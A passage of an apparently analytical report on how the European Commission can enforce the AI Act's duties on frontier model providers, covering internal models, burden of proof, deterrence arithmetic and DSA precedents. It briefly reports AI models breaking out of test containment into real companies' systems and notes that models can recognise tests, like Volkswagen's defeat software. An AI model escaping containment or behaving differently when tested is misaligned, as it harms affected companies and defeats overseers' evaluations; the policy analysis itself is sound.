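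The argument fails, or comes close to failing, for a model that never goes on sale. The guidelines explain how long the duties last for a regulated model, but a model has to become regulated first. The guidelines are also only the Commission's interpretation. The EU courts can disagree with them, and they cannot remove an exemption that the legislature put in the Act.

A recital states that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties, which supports the Commission, but it also excludes models used solely for research before release, which supports the companies. The companies probably have the stronger argument, because the exclusion also appears in the definition of a general-purpose AI model.

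The Commission's best case therefore starts from the models that OpenAI and Anthropic sell. It could argue that each company's procedures for assessing and containing those models during tests were inadequate, and cite the summer's incidents as evidence. Because the breaches happened before 2 August, the Commission would want to show that the same weak procedures were still in place after that date. It asked both companies what they had changed and is now assessing their replies, which may help.

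Soares reports that in September Google said a Gemini model had gained access to the systems of three real companies during a cybersecurity test. If a similar incident involved a model on sale in the EU and took place after 2 August, the Commission would not have to argue about the exemption or the start date for fines.

### Models used only inside a company

A developer's most capable model may be one that it has not released. OpenAI's prototype was more capable than GPT-5.6 Sol, and the company was testing it while no customer could use it. Lagodinsky told MLex that the risk "materializes with technological availability", not with a public launch. Even before its release, a model can break into a hospital's computer systems, or a thief can copy its weights.

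Under the same recital, the duties should not apply to a company's own model if the company uses it purely for internal processes that are not essential for providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. This implies that other internal uses can bring a model within the rules, which is presumably what the Commission had in mind when it told MLex that internal use might amount to placing a model on the market.

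How the recital applies depends on what the model does. Suppose a developer uses an unreleased model to check every request to its European chatbot for signs of misuse. The chatbot cannot run safely without the model, so the Commission could plausibly call it essential to the service. An unreleased model that sorts job applications from people in the EU affects their rights. A model that only helps engineers write the chatbot's code is a harder case. The engineers could work without it, but it becomes harder to call inessential as they hand more of the work to it.

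A model that researchers only run through tests is the least likely to be covered, even though such tests may involve the most dangerous abilities and the fewest safeguards. The developer also has some control over its legal position, because it can describe the model as a research prototype and postpone any release while it keeps learning from it. If it later decides to sell the model, the duties will apply, but too late to prevent an accident in the months before.

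Several of the Commission's powers would be of little use against an internal model, even if a court agreed that the duties applied. There is no EU supply to restrict and no customer's copy to recall. Scannell's statement to MLex that the AI Office cannot restrict models on the EU market is therefore nearly right in practice for internal models, but it is wrong for models on sale, because Article 93 allows the Commission to request such restrictions. For an internal model, the Commission would need to evaluate it and request mitigation inside the company, such as better isolation during tests. The company would challenge each step on the ground that the Act does not cover the model.

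The Commission can still learn something about internal models through released ones. If a developer used an internal model to produce training data for a commercial model, the Commission could ask about the internal model when checking the commercial model's risk assessment. It could also ask how the company protects the servers that hold both models. It would find it harder to justify questions about an internal model with no such connection to a released one.

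Regulators can also use the Code to oversee companies that signed it. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, suggested to Soares that regulators check whether signatories keep their promises to reassess risks after serious incidents and add safeguards when risks become unacceptable. Pandit also thought regulators should specify which measures they could require, perhaps including limits on internet access until a company had fixed a problem. Ordering a model off the market may not prevent the next incident, because a provider can say that it has shut that model down and moved to another.

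Küsters proposes a clear procedure for reporting accidents during testing before release, through the Code, guidance or a separate mechanism. He compares this with aviation, where independent investigators examine accidents on test flights as well as those involving certified aircraft. The Commission could set up a voluntary reporting procedure fairly quickly. The legislature would probably have to amend the Act to make the procedure binding for models that companies never release. Lagodinsky says an amendment will be necessary if the courts read the exemption broadly.

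## Whether the powers make developers' self-assessments credible

A developer's statement that its model is safe enough is credible if outsiders have good reason to think the developer would not make it falsely. The Commission can give them that reason by checking the statement, or by making a false one so risky that no sensible company would try it. How well either works depends on who must show what, and this changes from stage to stage:

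| Stage | What the provider must do | What the Commission must show |
|---|---|---|
| Release | Document the model and, if it has systemic risk, assess and reduce that risk, without having to convince anyone | Nothing, because it has no decision to make |
| Information request | Give correct and complete answers | That it needs the information to assess compliance |
| Evaluation | Give working access, including to the weights if the test requires it | That earlier answers were insufficient, or that it is investigating a systemic risk |
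| Mitigation request | Nothing beforehand, though it may dispute the findings | A serious and substantiated concern arising from its own evaluation |
| Withdrawal | Nothing beforehand, though it may argue for a milder measure | That withdrawal is necessary and appropriate, and probably also a breach or an identified systemic risk |
| Interim measure | Nothing beforehand | An urgent risk of serious damage and an apparent breach |
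| Fine | Nothing beforehand, though it may answer the preliminary findings | A breach, committed intentionally or negligently |

### Producing evidence and proving a case

The provider has to produce most of the evidence. It runs the tests, records the results, hands them over on request and gives evaluators access to the model. From the mitigation request onwards, the Commission has to use that evidence to establish a danger or a breach, and the provider only has to defend itself.

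Who bears the burden of proof matters most when the evidence is inconclusive. Suppose the AI Office evaluates a model for its usefulness in cyberattacks. Half the evaluators think it gives criminals a real advantage, and the other half think the tests were too artificial to tell. The Commission would struggle to call this a serious and substantiated concern, so the model would stay on sale. If the provider had to prove the model was safe, it could not sell the model on the same evidence.

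The Act does put the burden on the provider in a few places, such as when a company doesn't follow the Code. A company that wants its model left out of the systemic-risk class must also present substantiated arguments, which the Commission can reject if they are too weak.

Missing evidence can also count against the provider. Not having a proper risk assessment breaches Article 55, so the Commission can fine a provider without finding that its model is dangerous. This brings the Act closer to affirmative safety than it appears in the table. But a fine doesn't produce the missing assessment, and the Commission can't simply order one under Article 93.

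### The case that the powers are enough

The EU defends the Act by saying that developers must examine and reduce the dangers of their models or face "massive fines or even bans", according to Digital Journal's *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* (2026).

There are good reasons to think the Commission's powers make developers' self-assessments more credible. A company that exaggerates its testing in a blog post takes little risk under the AI Act, but if the Commission formally asks about the same tests, an incorrect answer is itself an offence, with the same maximum fine as neglecting the model's risks. A lie is also hard to maintain, because the company's test logs, contractors' invoices, incident reports and later replies must all be consistent with it, and every employee who knows the truth must stay quiet for years.

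Penalties for false answers make the facts in a self-assessment, such as how many tests the company ran, more reliable than its conclusion, which is arguably the most important part. A conclusion that the remaining risk is acceptable is an opinion, and the Commission would have trouble proving that the company did not hold it.

Deep access to a model helps the Commission check the conclusion of a provider's self-assessment, because its evaluators can run a harder test than the one the provider chose. Providers can't know in advance which models the evaluators will pick, so the possibility of an evaluation could improve many assessments even if the AI Office carries out only a few. This works only if providers consider an evaluation likely, and the Commission announced none in its first four months of enforcement. Defenders of the Act can fairly answer that four months is a short time, and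 that a regulator normally reads a company's documents before asking for its source code.

Lawfare treats the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, as a somewhat encouraging precedent. In its account, platforms that might have treated that law as a formality adjusted once the Commission began requesting information and publishing preliminary findings, although none of the early cases led to a fine in the first year. That account is an informed impression, because Lawfare does not measure how much the platforms changed.

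Brando Benifei, one of the Parliament's lead negotiators on the Act, also thinks the AI Office has the legal powers, but he told Soares that it needs "political backing, resources, and technical expertise" to use them immediately. He wants fines high enough to discourage irresponsible companies, which suggests he doesn't take deterrence for granted.

### The case for affirmative safety

*Affirmative Safety* (Wasil, Clymer, Krueger and colleagues, 2024) argues that companies developing or deploying high-risk AI should have to show in advance that their activities keep certain risks below thresholds set by a regulator. The approach comes from other dangerous fields, such as nuclear power. The technical evidence would cover the model's behaviour in tests, its internal activity and its training. Companies would also have to provide evidence about themselves, including their information security,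 safety culture and emergency plans. Because the proposal covers development as well as release, it would apply to internal models, which Chapter V mostly does not cover.

*Safety Cases for Frontier AI* (Buhl et al., 2024) discusses one form this evidence could take. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. For example, a provider might argue that its model cannot help an amateur build a weapon because it fails tasks that are easier than the real work, even after skilled testers spent 300 hours trying to get better answers. A reviewer can challenge any step in the argument. An information request, by contrast, might yield 3,000 pages and leave the AI Office to work out what they prove.

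Advocates of prior approval point out that the provider knows its model far better than any regulator, so it can show safety more easily than the Commission can show danger. Defenders of the Act answer that information requests and evaluations are meant to give the Commission this knowledge. They add that prior approval would not remove the Commission's disadvantage, because the regulator would still rely on documents the company had written.

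European car approval supports the defenders of the current powers. Until 2015, Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that recognised the official emissions test and reduced pollution during it. European authorities had approved the cars before they went on sale, and researchers at an American university helped to expose the deception by measuring exhaust on the road. AI models can also recognise tests, so official approval could give false assurance. Advocates of prior approval can still argue that a regulator should be able to refuse a model when it doubts the developer's documentation, whereas the Commission has to build a case before it can act on its doubts.

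The advocates also complain that the model reaches customers before it is reviewed. In the invented cases in earlier sections, people could use a dangerous model for ten weeks or more while the Commission followed its procedures. Prior approval would close that gap, but it would require many reviewers. Suppose ten developers each release four important versions a year, and reviewing each version takes five people two months. That is 400 person-months of work a year, or about 33 full-time reviewers, nearly the AI Office's whole safety team. With fewer reviewers, a queue would form and delay every release, including those that fix faults in older versions.

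Waiting would be harder for small developers than for large ones. Regulators might also become too cautious, because the public blames them for approving a harmful product but rarely notices the benefits lost when they delay a good one. Some companies would probably launch everywhere except Europe in the meantime. Advocates can answer that minor updates need no full review and that fees could pay for the staff, as drug companies' fees pay for most of the European Medicines Agency's budget. These measures would do more to shorten the queue for review than to reduce regulators' caution.

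The Act is hardest to defend when the harm is irreversible. A fine does not end an epidemic, and a recall largely fails once people have downloaded the weights. Defenders can reply that most harms from AI models, such as fraud and bad advice, are more limited, and that a rule designed for epidemics would be excessive for a model that mainly drafts emails. This is a reason to require advance proof from fewer models, but it does not weaken the case for requiring it from the most dangerous ones.

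Two groups of advisers to the Commission drew a similar distinction on 16 November 2026. Their statement, the Ethics Advice Mechanism's *The next phase of artificial intelligence*, would let lower-risk applications progress faster. It calls for stronger testing, human oversight and effective safeguards for "high-risk, highly autonomous or difficult-to-reverse deployments". Publishing the weights of a very capable model surely falls into that category.

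### How much doubt should delay a release

Part of this disagreement comes down to arithmetic. Let d be the probability that a model is dangerous, H the harm if a dangerous model goes on sale, and C the cost of delaying a safe one. Delay is worthwhile when

d × H > (1 − d) × C, or equivalently d > C / (C + H).

Suppose delaying a safe model costs €1 billion. If a dangerous model would do €2 billion of harm, delay is worthwhile only when the probability of danger exceeds one third, and it seems reasonable to ask the Commission for real evidence of danger. If the harm could reach €50 billion, the threshold falls to 1/51, or about 2 percent. Almost any serious unanswered question about the model would put the probability above that, so it makes more sense to have the provider answer the question first.

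The formula assumes that a delay prevents the harm. If criminals can get the same help from a rival's model, delaying this one achieves little. The formula also assumes that nobody can stop the harm once the model is on sale. For a danger that grows slowly, such as organised fraud, a quick withdrawal would avoid most of H, which makes the case for acting after release much stronger. People who disagree about affirmative safety may therefore be disagreeing about how sudden the worst harms would be, or how quickly the Commission can act.

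### When cheating pays

If providers do not have to prove safety in advance, the Commission has to rely heavily on deterrence. Gary Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1968), a classic of the economics of law, treats an offence as a choice in which the offender weighs the gain against the expected penalty. For a provider that is thinking of hiding a bad test result, cheating fails to pay when

p(F + qL) > G

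where:

- p is the chance that the Commission detects the deception and can prove it;
- F is the fine;
- q is the chance of withdrawal once the Commission has caught the provider;
- L is the provider's loss from withdrawal;
- G is its gain from cheating.

The invented provider with a turnover of €20 billion faces a maximum fine of €600 million. It makes a fifth of its sales in the EU, so nine months off the EU market would cost it €3 billion in sales. Its new model has just failed a cyber-risk test. Reporting and fixing the problem would delay the release and cost €300 million, which the company would save by hiding it.

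If the provider is sure the Commission would never withdraw the model, q is zero and only the fine counts. Honesty is then more profitable if p × 600 exceeds 300, so the chance of detection must be above 1/2. If the provider expects withdrawal in one case in ten, the expected penalty after detection rises to €900 million (600 + 0.1 × 3,000) and the required chance of detection falls to 1/3.

Both results assume the maximum fine. The required chance of detection is very different if the provider expects a smaller one:

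| Expected fine | No chance of withdrawal | 1 in 10 | 1 in 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| €600 million | 50% | 33% | 14% |
| €150 million | Cheating always pays | 67% | 18% |
| €30 million | Cheating always pays | 91% | 20% |

The lower rows may be more realistic. In April 2025 the Commission fined Apple €500 million under the Digital Markets Act, which allows fines of up to 10 percent of turnover. Apple's sales in the previous financial year were about €360 billion, so the fine was roughly 1.4 percent of the maximum. The same fraction of the invented provider's maximum would be about €8 million. Apple's breach concerned its app store, not safety, so the Commission might well be harsher with a company that hid a dangerous test result. Still, a cynical provider would not expect to be fined the maximum.

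In this table, the required chance of detection depends mostly on how realistic the threat of withdrawal is. If the provider expects withdrawal in half of all cases, the required chance is at most 20 percent, and the size of the fine hardly matters.

### What the model leaves out

Some of the model's omissions make cheating look more attractive than it is. A company caught lying about safety would probably lose customers outside Europe too, some of its best engineers might leave, and victims could sue. The model also leaves out employees who would refuse to take part.

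Other assumptions make cheating look less attractive than it is. Fines may come years later, and if the company discounts money at 15 percent a year, a €600 million fine in two years is worth about €454 million now. The chance of detection needed to deter cheating without withdrawal then rises from 50 to 66 percent. The gain from cheating can also be much larger than €300 million. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher, told Soares that competition keeps companies under strong pressure to move quickly. If releasing first is worth €900 million, even certain detection, the maximum fine and a one-in-ten chance of withdrawal would only cancel out the gain.

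Different people within a company also have different interests in these decisions. A manager whose bonus depends on the launch date may gain from hiding a result, while the shareholders pay the fine three years later.

The model's most serious omission is probably honest error. It covers only a provider that knows the truth and conceals it, but Anthropic discovered the earliest of its test incidents only about three months afterwards. A threat of punishment can't make a company report something it hasn't noticed. The Commission can punish negligence, which gives companies a reason to look. But a company that looks may find something alarming, and the Commission can later demand the record of it, so the company's lawyers might prefer that nobody run the test. To avoid rewarding ignorance, the Commission would have to treat failing to run a test about as severely as hiding one.

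The inequality does not include the harm to everyone else. Even if a fine makes cheating unprofitable on average, in some cases a company will still cheat or make a mistake, and thousands of people will suffer. The damage from a large enough disaster would exceed anything the company could pay.

### The chance of detection

To illustrate p, suppose providers release 40 important models a year and the AI Office examines ten of them closely. If the provider of an examined model has hidden a test, the Office finds the omission half the time. Its chance of catching a given deception is then 1/4 × 1/2, or 1/8. Suppose also that there is an independent one-in-five chance that an employee or outside researcher reveals the problem. The combined chance of detection is then 30 percent (1 − 7/8 × 4/5). If the Commission can prove three quarters of the detected cases, p is about 23 percent, well below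 both 1/2 and 1/3.

With these numbers, doubling the close examinations to 20 a year raises p to 30 percent. Doubling the chance that somebody speaks up raises p to about 36 percent, just enough to deter a provider that faces the maximum fine and a one-in-ten chance of withdrawal. With other numbers, doubling the examinations could have the larger effect, but a secure inbox for whistleblowers is cheaper than a second team of evaluators.

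Research on tax evasion also suggests that people report more honestly when the authorities have outside evidence. *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?* (Kleven, Knudsen, Kreiner and colleagues, 2011) reports on an experiment in which the Danish authorities audited a random part of a sample of more than 40,000 taxpayers. People hardly evaded tax on income that an employer or bank had also reported, but they evaded a substantial share of the tax on income that only they reported. Companies differ from individual taxpayers, but a developer's assessment of its own model resembles self-reported income, because the Commission often has no independent figure to compare it with and can't demand one from third parties.

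The summer's incidents fit this. The companies involved or outside researchers discovered them, and nothing on the public record suggests that the AI Office found any. The incidents show who usually sees a problem first, but they are only weak evidence about p, because they were accidents rather than false safety reports and most happened before the Commission's powers began.

Five members of the European Parliament from different political groups warned the Commission in a letter on 18 May that the AI Office's resources did "not appear aligned with the scale and complexity of its foreseen tasks", The Next Web reports. In their November statement, the Commission's scientific and ethics advisers recommend expanding Europe's capacity to evaluate AI independently of the companies that develop it. They also recommend that authorities learn from near misses, which the Act's reporting duty does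 not cover.

### Italy's blocks on ChatGPT and DeepSeek

Nobody has withdrawn a model under the AI Act, so evidence about q has to come from similar powers. Italy has the quickest examples. At the end of March 2023, its data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy, and OpenAI responded by blocking ChatGPT there. The authority objected, among other things, that OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting vast amounts of personal data to train its models and did not check users' ages. After the authority set out the changes it required, OpenAI added privacy notices, an age check and a way for people to object to the use of their data in training. It restored the service on 28 April.

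The authority also fined OpenAI €15 million in December 2024. OpenAI contested the decision and said the fine was nearly 20 times its revenue in Italy during the relevant period. But the four-week block had produced the changes long before then, which supports the model's implication that losing a market can matter more than a fine.

The authority moved even faster against the Chinese company DeepSeek. On 28 January 2025 it asked how the company handled personal data. DeepSeek replied that it did not operate in Italy and that EU law did not apply to it. On 30 January the authority ordered the company to stop processing Italian users' data, though anyone in Italy could still download the weights of DeepSeek's main model and run it.

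The Commission would find it harder to act as quickly as the Italian authority did. EU data protection law requires a company to be able to demonstrate that it complies, and the Italian authority could act largely because OpenAI and DeepSeek had not done so. It did not have to show that the models were dangerous, so the cases lend some support to affirmative safety. The authority also had an express power to limit data processing provisionally, whereas the Commission's power to order interim measures against a model provider is open to challenge.

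### The Digital Services Act record

The Commission's own record is mixed. Its most relevant success involved TikTok Lite, an app that gave users points for watching videos. On 22 April 2024 the Commission opened proceedings because it suspected that TikTok had launched the rewards programme in France and Spain without first assessing the risks, especially of addiction. It also said it intended to suspend the programme as an interim measure. TikTok suspended it voluntarily two days later. TikTok also committed to withdraw the programme from the EU permanently, and the Commission made this commitment binding on 5 August.

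The Commission's case over TikTok's rewards programme closely parallels one over a model released without a proper risk assessment, and the Commission settled it in 105 days. But the programme was a new extra feature offered in two countries, so TikTok gave up little. A developer would fight much harder to keep its leading model on the market.

The case against the social network X went more slowly. The Commission opened it in December 2023, and X stayed available throughout the case. In December 2025 the Commission fined the company €120 million for misleading users with its paid verification badges and for failures in advertising transparency and researchers' access to data. This was the first fine under the Digital Services Act, and it came more than two years after the Act's main duties began to apply.

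The cases are few, but they suggest that q is high for a feature the company can easily drop and low for its main product. Commission officials have reserved restriction, withdrawal and recall for "extreme cases". A provider that hid one bad test would probably expect a fine and a demand for better safeguards, so it falls near the left side of the deterrence table.

Withdrawing a model would also harm the European hospitals, banks and software companies that rely on it, and the provider knows this. The more Europe depends on a model, the larger the provider's loss L from a withdrawal, but the less likely the Commission is to order one. The advisers' statement recommends reducing strategic dependencies, which would make a threat of withdrawal more believable and reduce the harm to Europe from carrying it out.

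### Pressure from the United States

Most of the leading providers are American, and the US government has treated European technology rules as an attack on its companies. In August 2025 President Donald Trump threatened tariffs on countries whose technology regulation hits American companies, according to Euronews (2025), which also reported fears that the Commission would give in. Secretary of State Marco Rubio called the fine against X that December an attack on all American platforms. Later that month the State Department barred Thierry Breton, the former commissioner who had championed the Digital Services Act, and four European campaigners from entering the United States.

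A threatened tariff affects the Commission's calculation directly, but not the provider's. If withdrawing a model could cost European carmakers billions in tariffs, q falls, and perhaps F does too. Uuk cites a New York Times report that fears about competitiveness have slowed the AI Act's implementation. The newspaper also reported that Commission president Ursula von der Leyen and her colleagues had yet to decide whether to strengthen regulation, partly because of the economic and geopolitical drawbacks of acting alone.

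The evidence that the Commission has given in to pressure is weaker than the evidence that it has been pressured. It fined X despite the tariff threat. The 2026 amendments postponed the rules for high-risk systems but not those for models, and the enforcement powers took effect on schedule. After Trump dismissed existential risks from AI as a "hoax", Commission vice-president Henna Virkkunen said in the autumn that the EU would keep enforcing its rules and seeking an international agreement on AI safety. But none of this required the Commission to take a popular American model away from its users, which would be the hardest test of whether it can resist pressure.

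Virkkunen has also argued that the United States is reaching the same protections through its courts and state laws (Stan, 2026, *EU tech chief says AI guardrails are coming to the US anyway*). If she is right, deterrence becomes easier. A company that must already run a safety test for an American state saves little by skipping it in Europe, so G shrinks.

The industry's politics may be shifting too. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a pause so that safety research could catch up, and Soares reports that the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind backed the idea. Von der Leyen said she would bring the leading developers together to discuss how to "pace" the technology. It will be somewhat awkward for a company to object to EU measures that slow it down if its own chief executive has asked for a slowdown.

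### The criticism that enforcement is too slow

European politicians made the opposite criticism of the Commission that autumn. Uuk reports that Axel Voss, von der Leyen's party colleague, told Politico that the Commission's working methods were unsuited to such fast-changing developments. In July the European DIGITAL SME Alliance had called Europe's response to the Hugging Face breach "silence". The Commission was already talking to OpenAI in private, but private talks do little to deter other developers, who can judge p and q only from what they see.

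When a journalist asked in September about Amodei's proposal, a Commission spokesperson said that the EU had "everything in place" to enforce safeguards. On 9 October Virkkunen rejected the complaint that the Act was out of date. She told Reuters that lawmakers had anticipated new developments by requiring risk assessments, outside experts and continued monitoring (Dunya News, *EU tech chief Virkkunen says AI rules can tackle rogue systems*, 2026). She added that regulators were advising companies on how to evaluate their models and how long the assessments should take.

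This is a reasonable defence of the law, but Voss had mainly criticised its enforcement. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute made a similar point about the August letters, writing that "information requests on their own are not enough to enforce the AI Act". The letters were at least aimed widely. Uuk told Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, that MLex had reported that Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic all received questions. Lawfare describes Meta as the most prominent developer that has not signed the Code, so neither signing nor refusing to sign seems to exempt a company from questions.

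The Commission has not been especially slow to start compared with its earlier work. The main duties under the Digital Services Act began to apply to the largest platforms in late August 2023, and the Commission opened its case against X less than four months later. If it opens proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic in December 2026 or January 2027, as Bloomberg's sources expect, it will have done so four to six months after its powers began.

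Critics worry more about the delay after that. At the pace of the X case, a fine against either company would arrive around the end of 2028, when few customers would still be using the models involved. Binding commitments could come within months, as they did with TikTok Lite. But the companies will offer stronger commitments if they think the Commission is prepared to evaluate and restrict their models, and by early December 2026 it had not publicly done either.
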